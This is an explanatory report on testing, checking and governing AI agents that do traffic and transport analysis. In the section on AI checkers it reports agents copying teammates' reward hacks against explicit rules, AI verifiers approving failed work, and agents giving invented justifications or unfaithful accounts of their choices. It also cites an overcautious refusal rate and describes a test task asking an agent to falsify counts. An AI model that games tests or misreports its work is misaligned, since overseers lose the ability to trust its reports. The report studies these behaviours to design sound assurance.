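*An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection* (Ahmadi, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' predictions with people's answers. A chatbot showed 92 students at McGill University in Montreal pictures of five kinds of weather and asked how they would commute, which gave 454 usable choices. Nine language models then predicted each choice from a description of the student. The best model predicted 69.9 percent of the choices correctly without training on the survey. A random forest, a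 standard machine-learning method trained on other students' answers, got 69.6 percent right, and a conventional choice model got 44.7 percent.

The tie is less impressive than it looks. The researchers tested nine models with four kinds of prompt on the same 454 choices, so the best of the 36 results probably owes something to luck. In predicting only whether a student would choose an active way to travel, the random forest was right 88.8 percent of the time and the conventional model 81.2 percent, while no language model working from text without examples exceeded 79.1 percent. Much of the language models' success also came from knowing how the student usually travelled. For one small model, that information raised accuracy from 41.3 to 64.2 percent. The study doesn't report how accurate it would be to predict that every student travels as usual. The students were also only saying what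 they would do, and they might choose differently on an actual snowy morning.

### Believable people and valid models

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact as people would. They published the review, first titled *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Social scientists had long criticised older simulations for modelling people with crude rules and for lacking a firm connection to real data. Language models make the simulated people more believable, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that they may weaken the connection to real data further.

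They give three reasons. Nobody can trace why a language model made a particular choice, and the same prompt can produce different choices. The model may portray a group by its stereotype, or repeat an event from its training data instead of simulating it. It can also contradict the profile or memories of the person it is simulating. Many of the studies they reviewed relied only on judgements of whether the agents seemed believable. Even the strictest did not adequately show that the output was accurate enough for its intended purpose. For example, the Connecticut driver who takes 50 minutes to go three miles is believable as someone running errands, but the trip is useless for estimating traffic.

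The transport studies meet a higher standard than many of those, since all three compare their results with real respondents. But none of them compares its results with how people responded to an actual change, such as a new bus line or a fare increase, which is what a planner wants to forecast.

Too little variety among simulated people is a particular danger in traffic forecasts. Most studies that measured variety found that simulated people vary less than real ones, according to a review cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Suppose 1,000 commuters arrive evenly over an hour at a bridge that can carry 1,000 vehicles an hour, so nobody waits. If the simulated commuters have the same average arrival time but arrive evenly over half an hour, the simulation will show an average wait of 15 minutes and a wait of 30 minutes for the last driver. The agency might then widen the bridge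 to relieve a queue that doesn't exist.

### Where surveys are scarce

The case for simulated travellers is strongest in places that have no good alternative. Large household surveys are expensive and infrequent, and a small town may have to borrow trip rates from a city that resembles it only slightly. The Connecticut method needs only census and land-use data, and it runs on a local computer. Golrokh Amin and colleagues offer it as a complement for such places, not as a replacement for calibrated models where survey data exist. Consistent with their results, they also suggest using a statistical model to set how many trips people make and when, and the language model to fill in plausible purposes.

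A town without survey data for building a model also has none for checking one, but it can still afford a small survey. Trips per person vary so much that surveying 300 randomly chosen residents would give the average only to within about 0.3 trips. That is too rough for estimating travel between individual neighbourhoods, but enough to detect a shortfall like Connecticut's, which was about 0.5 trips. Asking the same people how long each trip took would also show whether the simulated residents drive at walking pace.

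## Measuring reliability and testing an agent before use

An agent given the same request and the same files can analyse a lane closure correctly one day and incorrectly the next. Average accuracy doesn't show this inconsistency because it combines results from many tasks, usually with only one attempt at each. A reliable agent gives an acceptable result every time it does the same task, even if someone words the request differently. If it fails, the failure is easy to notice and does limited harm.

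Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took this idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They score consistency (the same result on every run), robustness (the same result when wording or tools change slightly), predictability (confidence that matches the results) and safety (how bad the failures are). To score consistency, they run each task several times, find the share of runs *p* that succeed, and average this over all tasks:

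consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both average 60 percent on ten tasks. One always completes the same six and always fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other completes each task 60 percent of the time, so its consistency is 0.04. An agency could give the first agent those six tasks and keep the other four for staff, but it couldn't trust the second agent with any of the ten.

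### How errors add up

If a study takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it gets the whole study right 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). To get the whole study right 95 percent of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.7 percent of the time. The chance of at least one failure also grows when an agent repeats a task. An agent that passes a task 90 percent of the time passes it eight times in a row only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸).

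Both calculations assume that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. If errors never coincided in the same study, the 20-step figure would fall to 60 percent. If they all fell in the same few studies, it could be as high as 98 percent. Likewise, an agent that always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth would average 90 percent, and it would pass eight times in a row on 90 percent of tasks.

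Agents' errors tend to cluster, because an early mistake causes later ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through, or around step 4 in a 20-step run. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that between 20 and 48 percent of failures on three sets of agent tasks resembled earlier errors leading to later ones.

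An agency therefore can't work out an agent's reliability from its accuracy at each step. It has to test whole tasks.

### How consistent current models are

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and asked 18 models each question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

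The five most reliable models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86 percent on the stricter measure, in which every answer had to be right. Small gaps between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results also show why it matters whether failures are independent. It was right 97.8 percent of the time. If its failures had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right for 70 percent of the groups. It did so for 92.4 percent because it mostly failed the same questions on every attempt, so asking a question again would have revealed almost nothing.

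Changing the question was more informative. When one of the 12 best models failed on any of the four versions in a group, it usually failed on only one. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. An agency that tests only one wording of a request could easily miss the wording that causes errors.

These questions are harder for models than everyday requests because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. The models had no tools, and about 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results are more relevant to an agent that reads drawings than to one that uses a calculator.

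Rabanser and colleagues tested agents with tools on general research and customer service tasks. They ran each task five times with each of 15 models, and also reworded the requests and made tools fail on purpose. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request.

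The newest models in that study date from mid-2026, and more recent ones may not follow the pattern. On the stricter measure used by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable rose from 49.7 percent in version 5.1 to 73.7 percent in version 5.2, and GPT Astra rose from 83.4 percent in version 6 to 92.4 percent in version 6.2.

Failures are still hard to notice. In the same test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 14 percent for Google's models and 7 percent for OpenAI's. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' average confidence has come closer to their average success rate, but their confidence in individual answers doesn't consistently separate right ones from wrong ones.

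### Why a second agent is not an independent check

A common remedy is to have a second agent check the work. Suppose two models judge statements about a traffic study, such as "the count covers eastbound traffic only". One model accepts false statements 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. Both would accept a false statement 0.5 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but 5 percent of the time if the first model also accepted every false statement that the second did.

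Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

A test of 15 open models found a correlation of about 0.25 between errors in their written answers. At that correlation, the two models in the example would both be wrong in 2.1 percent of cases, four times the rate for independent errors. Choosing the checker from a different model family barely helped. In tests that read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, it lowered the correlation, but both models still accepted the same false statement about as often.

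Other studies found more overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models. Adding more AI checkers doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

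A checker may also accept a claim without examining the evidence. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI verifiers approved 49 percent of the submissions that failed an automatic test, or 22 percent if missing verdicts count as refusals to approve. Some verifiers had only repeated another agent's claim that the work was finished. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tested checkers on 24 records from computer-network tasks, in which the researchers had planted visible defects. Two fairly small models accepted all 24 records, while a simple program rejected them all. However, the researchers had written the program's rules for those kinds of defect.

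Agents that share their work can also copy one another's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent broke the rule, but 94 percent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

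Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

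Nobody has repeated the experiment with traffic studies, but the same thing could plausibly happen. If an agent met a delay target by lowering the simulated traffic, and the agency filed that study as accepted, later agents could take it as an example to follow. It would be safer to keep rejected studies out of any folder that agents can read, though Vaid hasn't tested whether removing a cheat stops it from spreading.

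*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI agents in chip design, identifies four conditions that make a check more independent: someone else decides whether to accept the work, someone else writes the requirements, the check uses a different method, and the agent can't see the test data. Counting the vehicles that enter a closed street, as suggested for Mill Street, would meet the second and third conditions if an engineer wrote the requirement. A second agent can still point out possible errors, but its approval adds much less assurance than one would expect from the separate error rates.

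### Designing the acceptance test

An acceptance test covers the whole agent, including its model, tools, documents and settings, on the agency's own work. A city that wants an agent to study junctions and lane closures might include these tasks:

| Kind of task | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Past study | The original counts and drawings for a closure the city has already analysed | The right lane, and a delay within an agreed margin of the checked answer |
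| Reworded request | "Kerb lane" becomes "right-hand lane" | The same lane and the same delay |
| Missing input | A count sheet with an hourly total but no 15-minute volumes | The agent asks for them, or states its assumption |
| Contradictory inputs | A drawing with two lanes and a network file with three | The agent reports the conflict before simulating |
| Task to refuse | "Lower the traffic counts until this junction gets a D" | The agent declines and leaves the counts unchanged |
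| Broken tool | The simulator returns an empty file | The agent reports the failure and gives no delay figure |

Past studies need checking before they can serve as an answer key. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of 50 airline tasks from an established test because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Two engineers should rework each study separately and settle any disagreement. The city also has to remove the original reports from the agent's document store and block web searches for them. Otherwise the agent could find the answers instead of working them out.

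Tasks the agent should refuse need legitimate counterparts, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would pass that part of the test. For example, an engineer may reasonably ask how far traffic would have to fall for the junction to get a D, and the agent should answer. Claude Opus 5.5 was overcautious on the harmless questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, refusing 1.6 percent of the time, which lowered its score on the strict measure by 4.4 points.

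The city should run each task about five times, with several wordings. Each run should start in a fresh session with a clean copy of the files, so that the agent can't reuse an earlier answer.

A program, rather than an AI judge, should score whatever it can, such as the lane number, the input volumes and the delay, because AI judges can be unreliable at this. An audit in *Veritas* (2026) found that the AI judge in one published test changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. If the city uses an AI judge, the judge should rerun the simulation, as Liu and colleagues' separate judge did, and not just read the agent's report.

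The scoring software can be wrong too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a system in which AI verifiers test software written by other agents. Between 0.7 and 2.3 percent of the verifiers' tests were wrong, but the researchers' test program caused more errors. It silently failed every test of a certain type, and the researchers found out only because an agent disputed the results. The city should therefore run some known right and wrong answers through the scoring program before testing an agent.

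### Scoring by severity

Counting every error equally can favour the more dangerous agent. Suppose agent A leaves the units out of a table in 20 of 100 studies, while agent B closes the wrong lane in 3 of 100 and doesn't mention it. B is more accurate, at 97 percent against 80, but a reader will notice missing units at once and may never notice that the wrong lane was closed.

Weighting errors by severity may not correct this. Rabanser and colleagues assign weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to low, medium and high severity. With those weights, A's errors add up to 5 points and B's to 3, so B still scores better. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate limit. The city could similarly set one limit for all errors and a much stricter one for silent errors that would change a recommendation. Under that rule, A might pass after a small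 repair, while B would fail.

The limits should also depend on what the agent will do. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time may be useful for drafting studies that an engineer then checks, but it would be unacceptable if its results took effect without review.

### How many runs are enough

A small test gives only a rough estimate of an agent's reliability. If an agent passes 9 of 10 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures, because an agent that fails 10 percent of the time has about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 independent runs in a row.

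To find the highest failure rate *f* that *n* clean runs leave plausible, solve

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For larger tests, the upper limit is close to 3 divided by *n*. The table gives this limit and the corresponding one for a test with a single failure.

| Independent runs | Failure rate still plausible after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
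| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Showing that an agent fails less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one fails. Even a perfect score on a set of 30 tasks, like the one Li and Ke used for their simulation agent, wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 9 percent.

Running 60 tasks five times each can provide less evidence of reliability than running 300 different tasks. If the agent does the same thing on every repeat, the test contains only 60 independent results, and a failure rate of 4.9 percent remains plausible even after a perfect score. Repeats show whether the agent is consistent, but new tasks are needed to test whether it can handle a wider range of work. The tasks also need to resemble the agency's real work, because success on 300 easy lane closures is weak evidence that the agent can handle a complicated junction.

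Preparing the answers for a test costs much more than the computing. Running DeepSeek on the harder set of SimSkill tasks cost about $5 a task, so 300 runs would cost around $1,500. If two engineers each spend half a day on every past study, 60 studies take 60 working days of staff time.

A program can produce some of the extra tasks. It could take one checked street network and generate hundreds of closure requests with different lanes and hours, each with a known correct lane number. These would test whether the agent closes the right lane but not whether its delay estimate is realistic, so the city would still need some full studies.

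Testing can't practically rule out very rare failures. Showing that an agent makes a dangerous change less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs in which it never makes that change. Withholding the permission the agent would need to make the change is usually easier.

### A trial alongside staff

After the test, the agent should work on current studies for a few months while staff do the same studies as usual. The agency should use only the staff's results. Staff should finish each study before seeing the agent's answer, because people can defer to an agent too readily. In a study of 40 sessions, Kim and colleagues found that people paired with AI agents often slipped into approving the work quickly.

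A six-month trial in an office that does five studies a month would cover only 30 studies, too few to establish a low failure rate. The trial is still useful because live work includes problems nobody thought to test, such as a contractor's new count-sheet format or a street that has changed its name. Each can become a new test task.

The trial also shows how often staff make mistakes. When the two results differ, a third person should find out why without knowing which came from the agent. If staff make a serious error in 6 percent of studies and the agent in 4 percent, rejecting the agent for being imperfect would make little sense. But 30 studies are too few to tell these rates apart, so the office would need to pool results with other offices or use the larger set of past studies.

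*Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) recommends keeping results from recorded data, simulated control and live operation separate, and testing on places and periods not used in development. An agent that does well on last year's downtown counts may do worse on this year's suburban counts.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. The agency should rerun the whole test when the model changes, even if the supplier describes the new model as better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 percent on the strict measure, lower than the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon at 85.8 percent.

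The model can also change without the agency doing anything. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could run their evaluation, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. An agency that had approved an agent built on the older model would have been using a different agent from then on.

Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. Developers can choose how much reasoning many models do before answering, and a supplier might reduce it to save money. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on the strict measure. Its score on images fell by only 3.1 points, so a retest limited to reading drawings would have missed nearly all of the decline.

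After a tool update, the agency can start by rerunning the test tasks that use that tool. A new version of SUMO, for example, could change a default setting, so that the agent gets a different delay from the same files. When a manual is revised, the agency needs to update the expected answers as well as rerun the tasks. Some tasks should have different answers under the old and new editions, to show whether the agent is still using the old one.

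If nothing appears to have changed, a monthly run of perhaps 20 tasks can catch a large drop in performance. A small drop is easier to detect if the agency compares the same tasks before and after. Suppose an agent passes 95 of 100 tasks before an update and 85 after it, with ten tasks newly failing and none newly passing. If the update had made no difference, all ten changes would be failures only about once in 1,000 times. The same drop would be weaker evidence if the two tests had used different tasks.

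The agency should keep part of the test secret and replace some tasks each year. A supplier that sees the tasks can tune its agent to do them without making it better at anything else.

### Shared transport benchmarks

Few agencies can build and maintain a large test alone, and products are hard to compare when agencies use different tests. The company Numobility and the Texas Transportation Institute have proposed a shared test, *TransportationBench*. It would begin with 75 questions and scenarios on road safety, written with certified safety professionals, and later extend to planning and traffic operations. One part would test knowledge against the standards for professional certificates. Another would test practical work, ending with a task in which a team of agents helps study a whole road corridor.

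The practical part is more useful for judging agents, because a model can state the rules for a safety audit correctly and still miss a hazard in the photographs. Seventy-five items would also be only a modest start, because an agent with a perfect score could still plausibly fail almost 4 percent of the time.

The TransportationBench proposal reached the semi-finals of a federal competition for infrastructure ideas. It isn't among the four finalists, chosen from 448 submissions, listed in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Final Four in $1 Million ARPA-I Ideas Challenge* (2026). The proposers estimated that development would take 12 to 18 months. The models they planned to test first, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, are already out of date.

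*MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a finished benchmark for route planning. It draws on 100,000 real requests from users of Amap, a Chinese map service, covering more than 350 cities. A user might ask for a driving route to Shanghai Disneyland that avoids tolls. Because live traffic changes constantly, the researchers recorded the map service's answers once and replay them whenever an agent makes a matching call. Every agent therefore gets the same traffic data, and new roadworks don't affect later retests.

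A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in the main comparison, 69 percent on a sample of 7,098 requests. Agents did worst on requests that included preferences, such as avoiding a particular road. All the models are about a year old, so current ones may score much higher.

Replaying recorded answers may hide small errors, because when an agent asks about a location slightly different from the recorded one, the system can return the answer for the nearest recorded point. If the agent takes a sensible approach that the researchers didn't record, the call may fail and count against it. Song and colleagues also removed ambiguous requests and didn't let agents ask questions, so a high score wouldn't show that an agent notices missing information.

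An agency could use the same technique in its own acceptance test by saving a copy of the street map, the traffic counts and any live feeds. It doesn't need to record SUMO's output, because runs with the same version and seed are repeatable. Running SUMO during the test also lets the agent try an approach nobody anticipated and still get a proper result.

Other public tests cover parts of the analyst's work. The IEEE Big Data Cup's *TrafficFlowBench* is a 2026 competition to reconstruct and predict traffic on a real urban freeway network from incomplete data, and it accepts entries from language-model agents. Only 15 of the 80 SimSkill tasks come with input files such as detector counts, so most don't test whether an agent can handle an agency's messy data. Agencies can use these tests to shortlist products, then run the shortlisted agents on their own past studies.

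## Who checks the agent's work and answers for it

An acceptance test can't rule out every failure, so most agencies will also want a qualified engineer to review each result. Some people conclude that this review is enough and that the agent needs no separate assurance. Their argument rests on four premises about the engineer, who must:

- be able to see an error in the material provided
- have time to look for it
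- stay attentive, even after months of good results
- have the authority to reject the work, and use it.

All four have to hold for the same study. If each held for nine studies in ten, independently of the others, the review would work as intended for only about two thirds of studies.

### Whether the reviewer can see the error

An engineer who reads that a lane closure adds 39 seconds of delay can't tell from that figure whether the agent closed the right lane. Experience helps engineers catch absurd results, such as a negative speed, but errors like swapping turn bays or using hourly volumes in place of peak flows produce plausible results.

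An agent's own warnings are a poor guide to where its errors are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models usually expressed no doubt about their wrong answers, and the lane layouts that Claude marked as doubtful in Tempe included only half of its errors.

The reviewer also has to know the method the agent used. If an agency buys an agent because none of its staff can run SUMO, it has nobody who can review the agent's SUMO work.

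### Time and attention

Suppose an office produces five studies a month and a senior engineer spends six hours reviewing each, or 30 hours in total. With an agent, the office could produce 40. Reviewing those with the same care would take 240 hours a month, about one and a half full-time jobs. If the engineer still has only 30 hours, each study gets 45 minutes.

Reviewers' attention is harder to plan for. People tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, which is called automation bias. In an October 2026 letter about an AI tool for air traffic (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), US lawmakers raised this problem and noted that overwork makes it worse. They cited a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

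That review predates language models, and much of the research it covers concerned people monitoring automated equipment, such as cockpit systems. The quick approvals in *TeamBench* are more recent evidence. Neither source measured how well engineers review traffic studies.

Automation bias can cancel out the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 4 of 100 studies and a wary reviewer catches 80 percent of them, so 0.8 errors per 100 studies get through. A newer agent makes a serious error in only 2 of 100, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only 40 percent, so 1.2 get through. A reviewer who checks five of the newer agent's studies a month would receive one with a serious error only about once every ten months, and so would get little practice at finding them.

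An agency can test its reviewers by planting known errors in some studies and counting how many they catch. It must tell reviewers about the practice and remove every planted error before a study leaves the office. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. But if reviewers catch only 3 of 20, that is enough to show that the review is not working.

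### Authority and the engineer's seal

A reviewer may have the formal right to reject a study but little practical chance of doing so if the council votes on it the next day. A professional licence gives some engineers a stronger position.

US states license professional engineers, and many engineering documents need a licensed engineer's seal. An engineer who seals a document certifies that they prepared it or were in responsible charge of the work, and accepts professional responsibility for it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, the organisation of the state licensing boards, defines responsible charge in its model law as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work.

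To meet that definition for a study done by an agent, the engineer would need to approve the method and inputs beforehand, be able to follow and change the work, and make the engineering decisions personally. Reading the finished report is not enough. An engineer who can't meet these requirements has a professional duty to withhold the seal, whatever the deadline.

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents engineers but does not license them, has applied this principle to AI. In its case, an engineer used AI tools to draft a report and design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the designs only a cursory review, and they reached the client with faulty dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the designs, though it did not object to the use of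 AI drafting tools as such.

An engineer's seal establishes who is responsible for an error, but it doesn't make the error easier to find. If an office gives an engineer 45 minutes to review and seal each study, the engineer is accountable for the work but can check very little of it. Much planning work, such as ridership analysis or a summary of public comments, needs no seal, so its reviewer can't cite a professional licence as grounds for refusing to approve it.

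### The comparison with junior staff

Defenders of review can fairly reply that agencies already rely on junior staff and consultants, who also misread drawings and choose wrong inputs. Senior engineers check the parts most likely to be wrong, ask questions and send work back, without redoing every calculation. Most roads and signals still work acceptably. It would be unreasonable to demand perfection from an agent when the typical professional traffic forecast is off by 17 percent.

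The reply is right that an agent doesn't have to be perfect. Comparing the errors that remain after review in both kinds of study, as it suggests, is a fair test. But reviewing a colleague's work depends on conditions that may not hold for an agent.

A senior engineer knows which tasks a particular junior finds difficult, and a junior who is out of their depth often asks for help or hands in rough work. An agent may instead write up an invented justification as smoothly as a real one, as the Wisconsin models did. A junior can also usually remember why they chose a count. An agent asked the same question can produce an explanation, but it may not describe what actually led to the choice, so the reviewer needs the log.

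A junior employee will probably not repeat a mistake after being corrected, but an agent may unless someone changes its instructions or tools. A new version of the model can also bring different mistakes. A consulting firm has its own engineers check its work, and it can lose its reputation or have to pay for a bad study. The agency has to arrange equivalent checks and accountability for an agent, so it still needs the separate assurance that the original argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

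Review of human work can also fail badly, as one of Britain's best-documented transport failures shows.

### The West Coast rail franchise

On 15 August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would replace Virgin in running passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line, for more than 13 years. On 3 October the department cancelled the competition because of serious technical flaws. Sam Laidlaw, a company executive who sat on the department's board, led the inquiry that followed. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) traced the flaws to one part of the evaluation.

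The department feared that a winning bidder might promise too much and go bankrupt. It could therefore require the bidder's parent company to commit a subordinated loan, which would be repaid only after other creditors. To set the amount, officials were to run each bid through a model with 500 possible economic futures. They would raise the loan until the operator went bankrupt in no more than 22 of them, or 4.4 percent.

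Members of the project team knew early on that the model had been built for another purpose, to work out how payments should vary with the national economy. The way officials used it led to two errors.

The first mistake was that officials read the model's loan figure, which was in 2010 prices, as the actual amount the parent would have to provide. At 3 percent inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices becomes about £151 million by 2024. According to the inquiry, the mistake made the loan figures too low by nearly 50 percent.

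The other error concerned elasticity, which measures how strongly rail revenue responds to the economy. With an elasticity *e*, revenue changes roughly as

new revenue = old revenue × (new GDP / old GDP)^e

The model used 1.4, while the guidance to bidders specified 1.8 for a related step. If GDP falls 5 percent short, revenue of £1 billion drops by about £69 million with 1.4 and £88 million with 1.8. Using 1.8 throughout would have made some of the required loans two to three times as large. Ernst & Young, which tested the model for the inquiry, estimated that with 1.8 and the loans actually requested, bidders could have gone bankrupt in about 150 of the 500 scenarios (30 percent).

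The model ran normally throughout, and the loans it produced looked plausible. An agent could easily make the same price mistake if a tool returned "126" without the price year.

In June 2012 a committee of senior officials departed from the published method and set the loans at £190 million for FirstGroup and £40 million for Virgin, using its own view of suitable amounts. The project team's leader later wrote that the committee thought a contract of this size should not go without a loan, though the guidance had suggested that a bid within the bankruptcy limit would need none.

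Several people could have stopped the award, and the four premises help explain why they didn't. The minister couldn't see the problem because the briefing on 3 August wrongly stated that the loan had been calculated to keep the risk of bankruptcy at 4.4 percent. Staff were overstretched. Internal and external reviewers had identified significant risks, but the award went ahead because of pressure to finish on time.

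Virgin then sent the department a critical report by its financial advisers. A deputy director did a "high level review" of it. The stated aim was to be able to assure the minister that nothing in the report stood in the way of her decision. A reviewer with that aim is unlikely to look hard for reasons not to go ahead.

The department's lines of authority also failed. Its outside lawyers raised a concern within days of the committee meeting. But in the seven weeks before the announcement, nobody appears to have given senior decision-makers a full account of how the loans had been set. Laidlaw found a culture of "limited ownership and ineffective oversight".

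The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also found unclear roles, weak governance and inadequate quality assurance. Parliament's transport committee wanted to know why ministers and senior officials had been misled (UK Parliament, *Cancellation of InterCity West Coast franchise competition report published*). Forster (2012) reported in *DfT’s reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story* that Virgin received a two-year extension.

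The inquiry took no view on whether Virgin would have won without the errors. Laidlaw saw no evidence of deliberate bias against the company, but his team had not been able to fully search officials' emails.

### Four roles, with a person answerable for each

After the cancellation, Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed how departments check their models. He recommended that every model behind an important decision have suitable checks and one senior person responsible for it. His review led to the Aqua Book, the British government's guide to producing and checking analysis.

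*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the current edition of the UK government guidance, names four roles: commissioner, analyst, analytical assurer and approver. The first edition named only the first three as main roles. The table applies all four to the closure of Mill Street.

| Role | What the person does | How an agent can help |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Decides what the city needs to know, agrees the method and accepts the finished study as fit for that purpose | Point out gaps in the request |
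| Analyst | Designs the study, carries it out and checks it | Do most of the work, including the simulation |
| Assurer | Reviews the analyst's checks, adds others and reports errors | Run tests that the assurer has chosen |
| Approver | Confirms that the study has had enough checking | List missing files or signatures |

A team can fill a role, but one person has to be accountable for it. An agent can't be that person, because it can't lose a licence or a job, or explain itself to a council. An engineer therefore has to be the lead analyst, even if the agent does nearly all of the analyst's work.

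An agent can't serve as the assurer, though this is the role an agency will be most tempted to give it. The Aqua Book allows one person to hold several roles in a quick or simple study, but the analyst and the assurer must always be separate. An agent that checks its own simulation breaks this rule. A second agent is less independent than it looks because models often make the same mistakes, and a person would still have to decide which tests matter and whether the results are good enough.

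The rule also means that human review of an agent's study can fall short of independent assurance. The engineer in responsible charge has chosen the method, approved the inputs and directed the work, and is therefore the analyst. If the agency also counts this engineer as the independent reviewer, the study has no assurer.

The Aqua Book calls for checking in proportion to the risk, judged by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, which limits the expense of having a second person check every study. A colleague could check a monthly count of bus transfers in ten minutes by confirming the dates, settings and query version, while a bypass forecast may need an outside expert. New methods need more checking than familiar ones, so an agency should start with more review than it expects to need and reduce it as results come in.

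When there is too little time for proper checks, the analyst should say so in an assurance statement, which briefly describes the checks done and the study's known limits. A department that hires a consultant to do a study remains accountable for the study's quality.

The Aqua Book usually treats AI models as black boxes, meaning that nobody can easily follow how they turn an input into an output. It therefore puts more weight on the design of the study and on having experts validate the results. An agent is only partly a black box. Nobody can trace why the language model chose one traffic count over another, but a reviewer can inspect the count itself, the network file and the SUMO settings without understanding the model, if the agency keeps them.

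### A review package

The agent's developer should therefore have each study produce a package for the assurer. For Mill Street it might contain:

| Item | Example | What the reviewer can find |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with sources | 2,400 vehicles an hour, with the count sheet, its date and the direction counted | A count for both directions, or from a holiday |
| Assumptions | Half of the drivers switch to the parallel street | A guess that looks like a measurement |
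| Tool calls | The command that closed the street, with the road segment's name and the hours | The wrong street, or a closure that ends at 5 p.m. |
| Files to rerun the study | Network, trips, settings, random seed and software version | A reported delay that the simulation didn't produce |
| Sensitivity tests | The delay with 10 percent more traffic, or with fewer drivers switching | A conclusion that depends on one weak assumption |
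| What nobody checked | Signal timings on the parallel street | A gap that needs a site visit or a warning in the report |

Ordinary software should assemble as much of this as possible from the logs and files. If the agent writes the list of tool calls from memory, it may leave out a failed attempt or describe a call it planned instead of the one it made. The software can also compare each number in the report with the simulator's output, so the engineer doesn't have to.

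The Aqua Book's assumptions log is a good model for an agent's log. For each assumption, it records the likely effect, the reliability, when and why someone made it, and who signed it off. An agent's log also has to show whether the assumption came from the user, a document, a software default, or the agent itself, so that an engineer can go straight to the ones the agent introduced.

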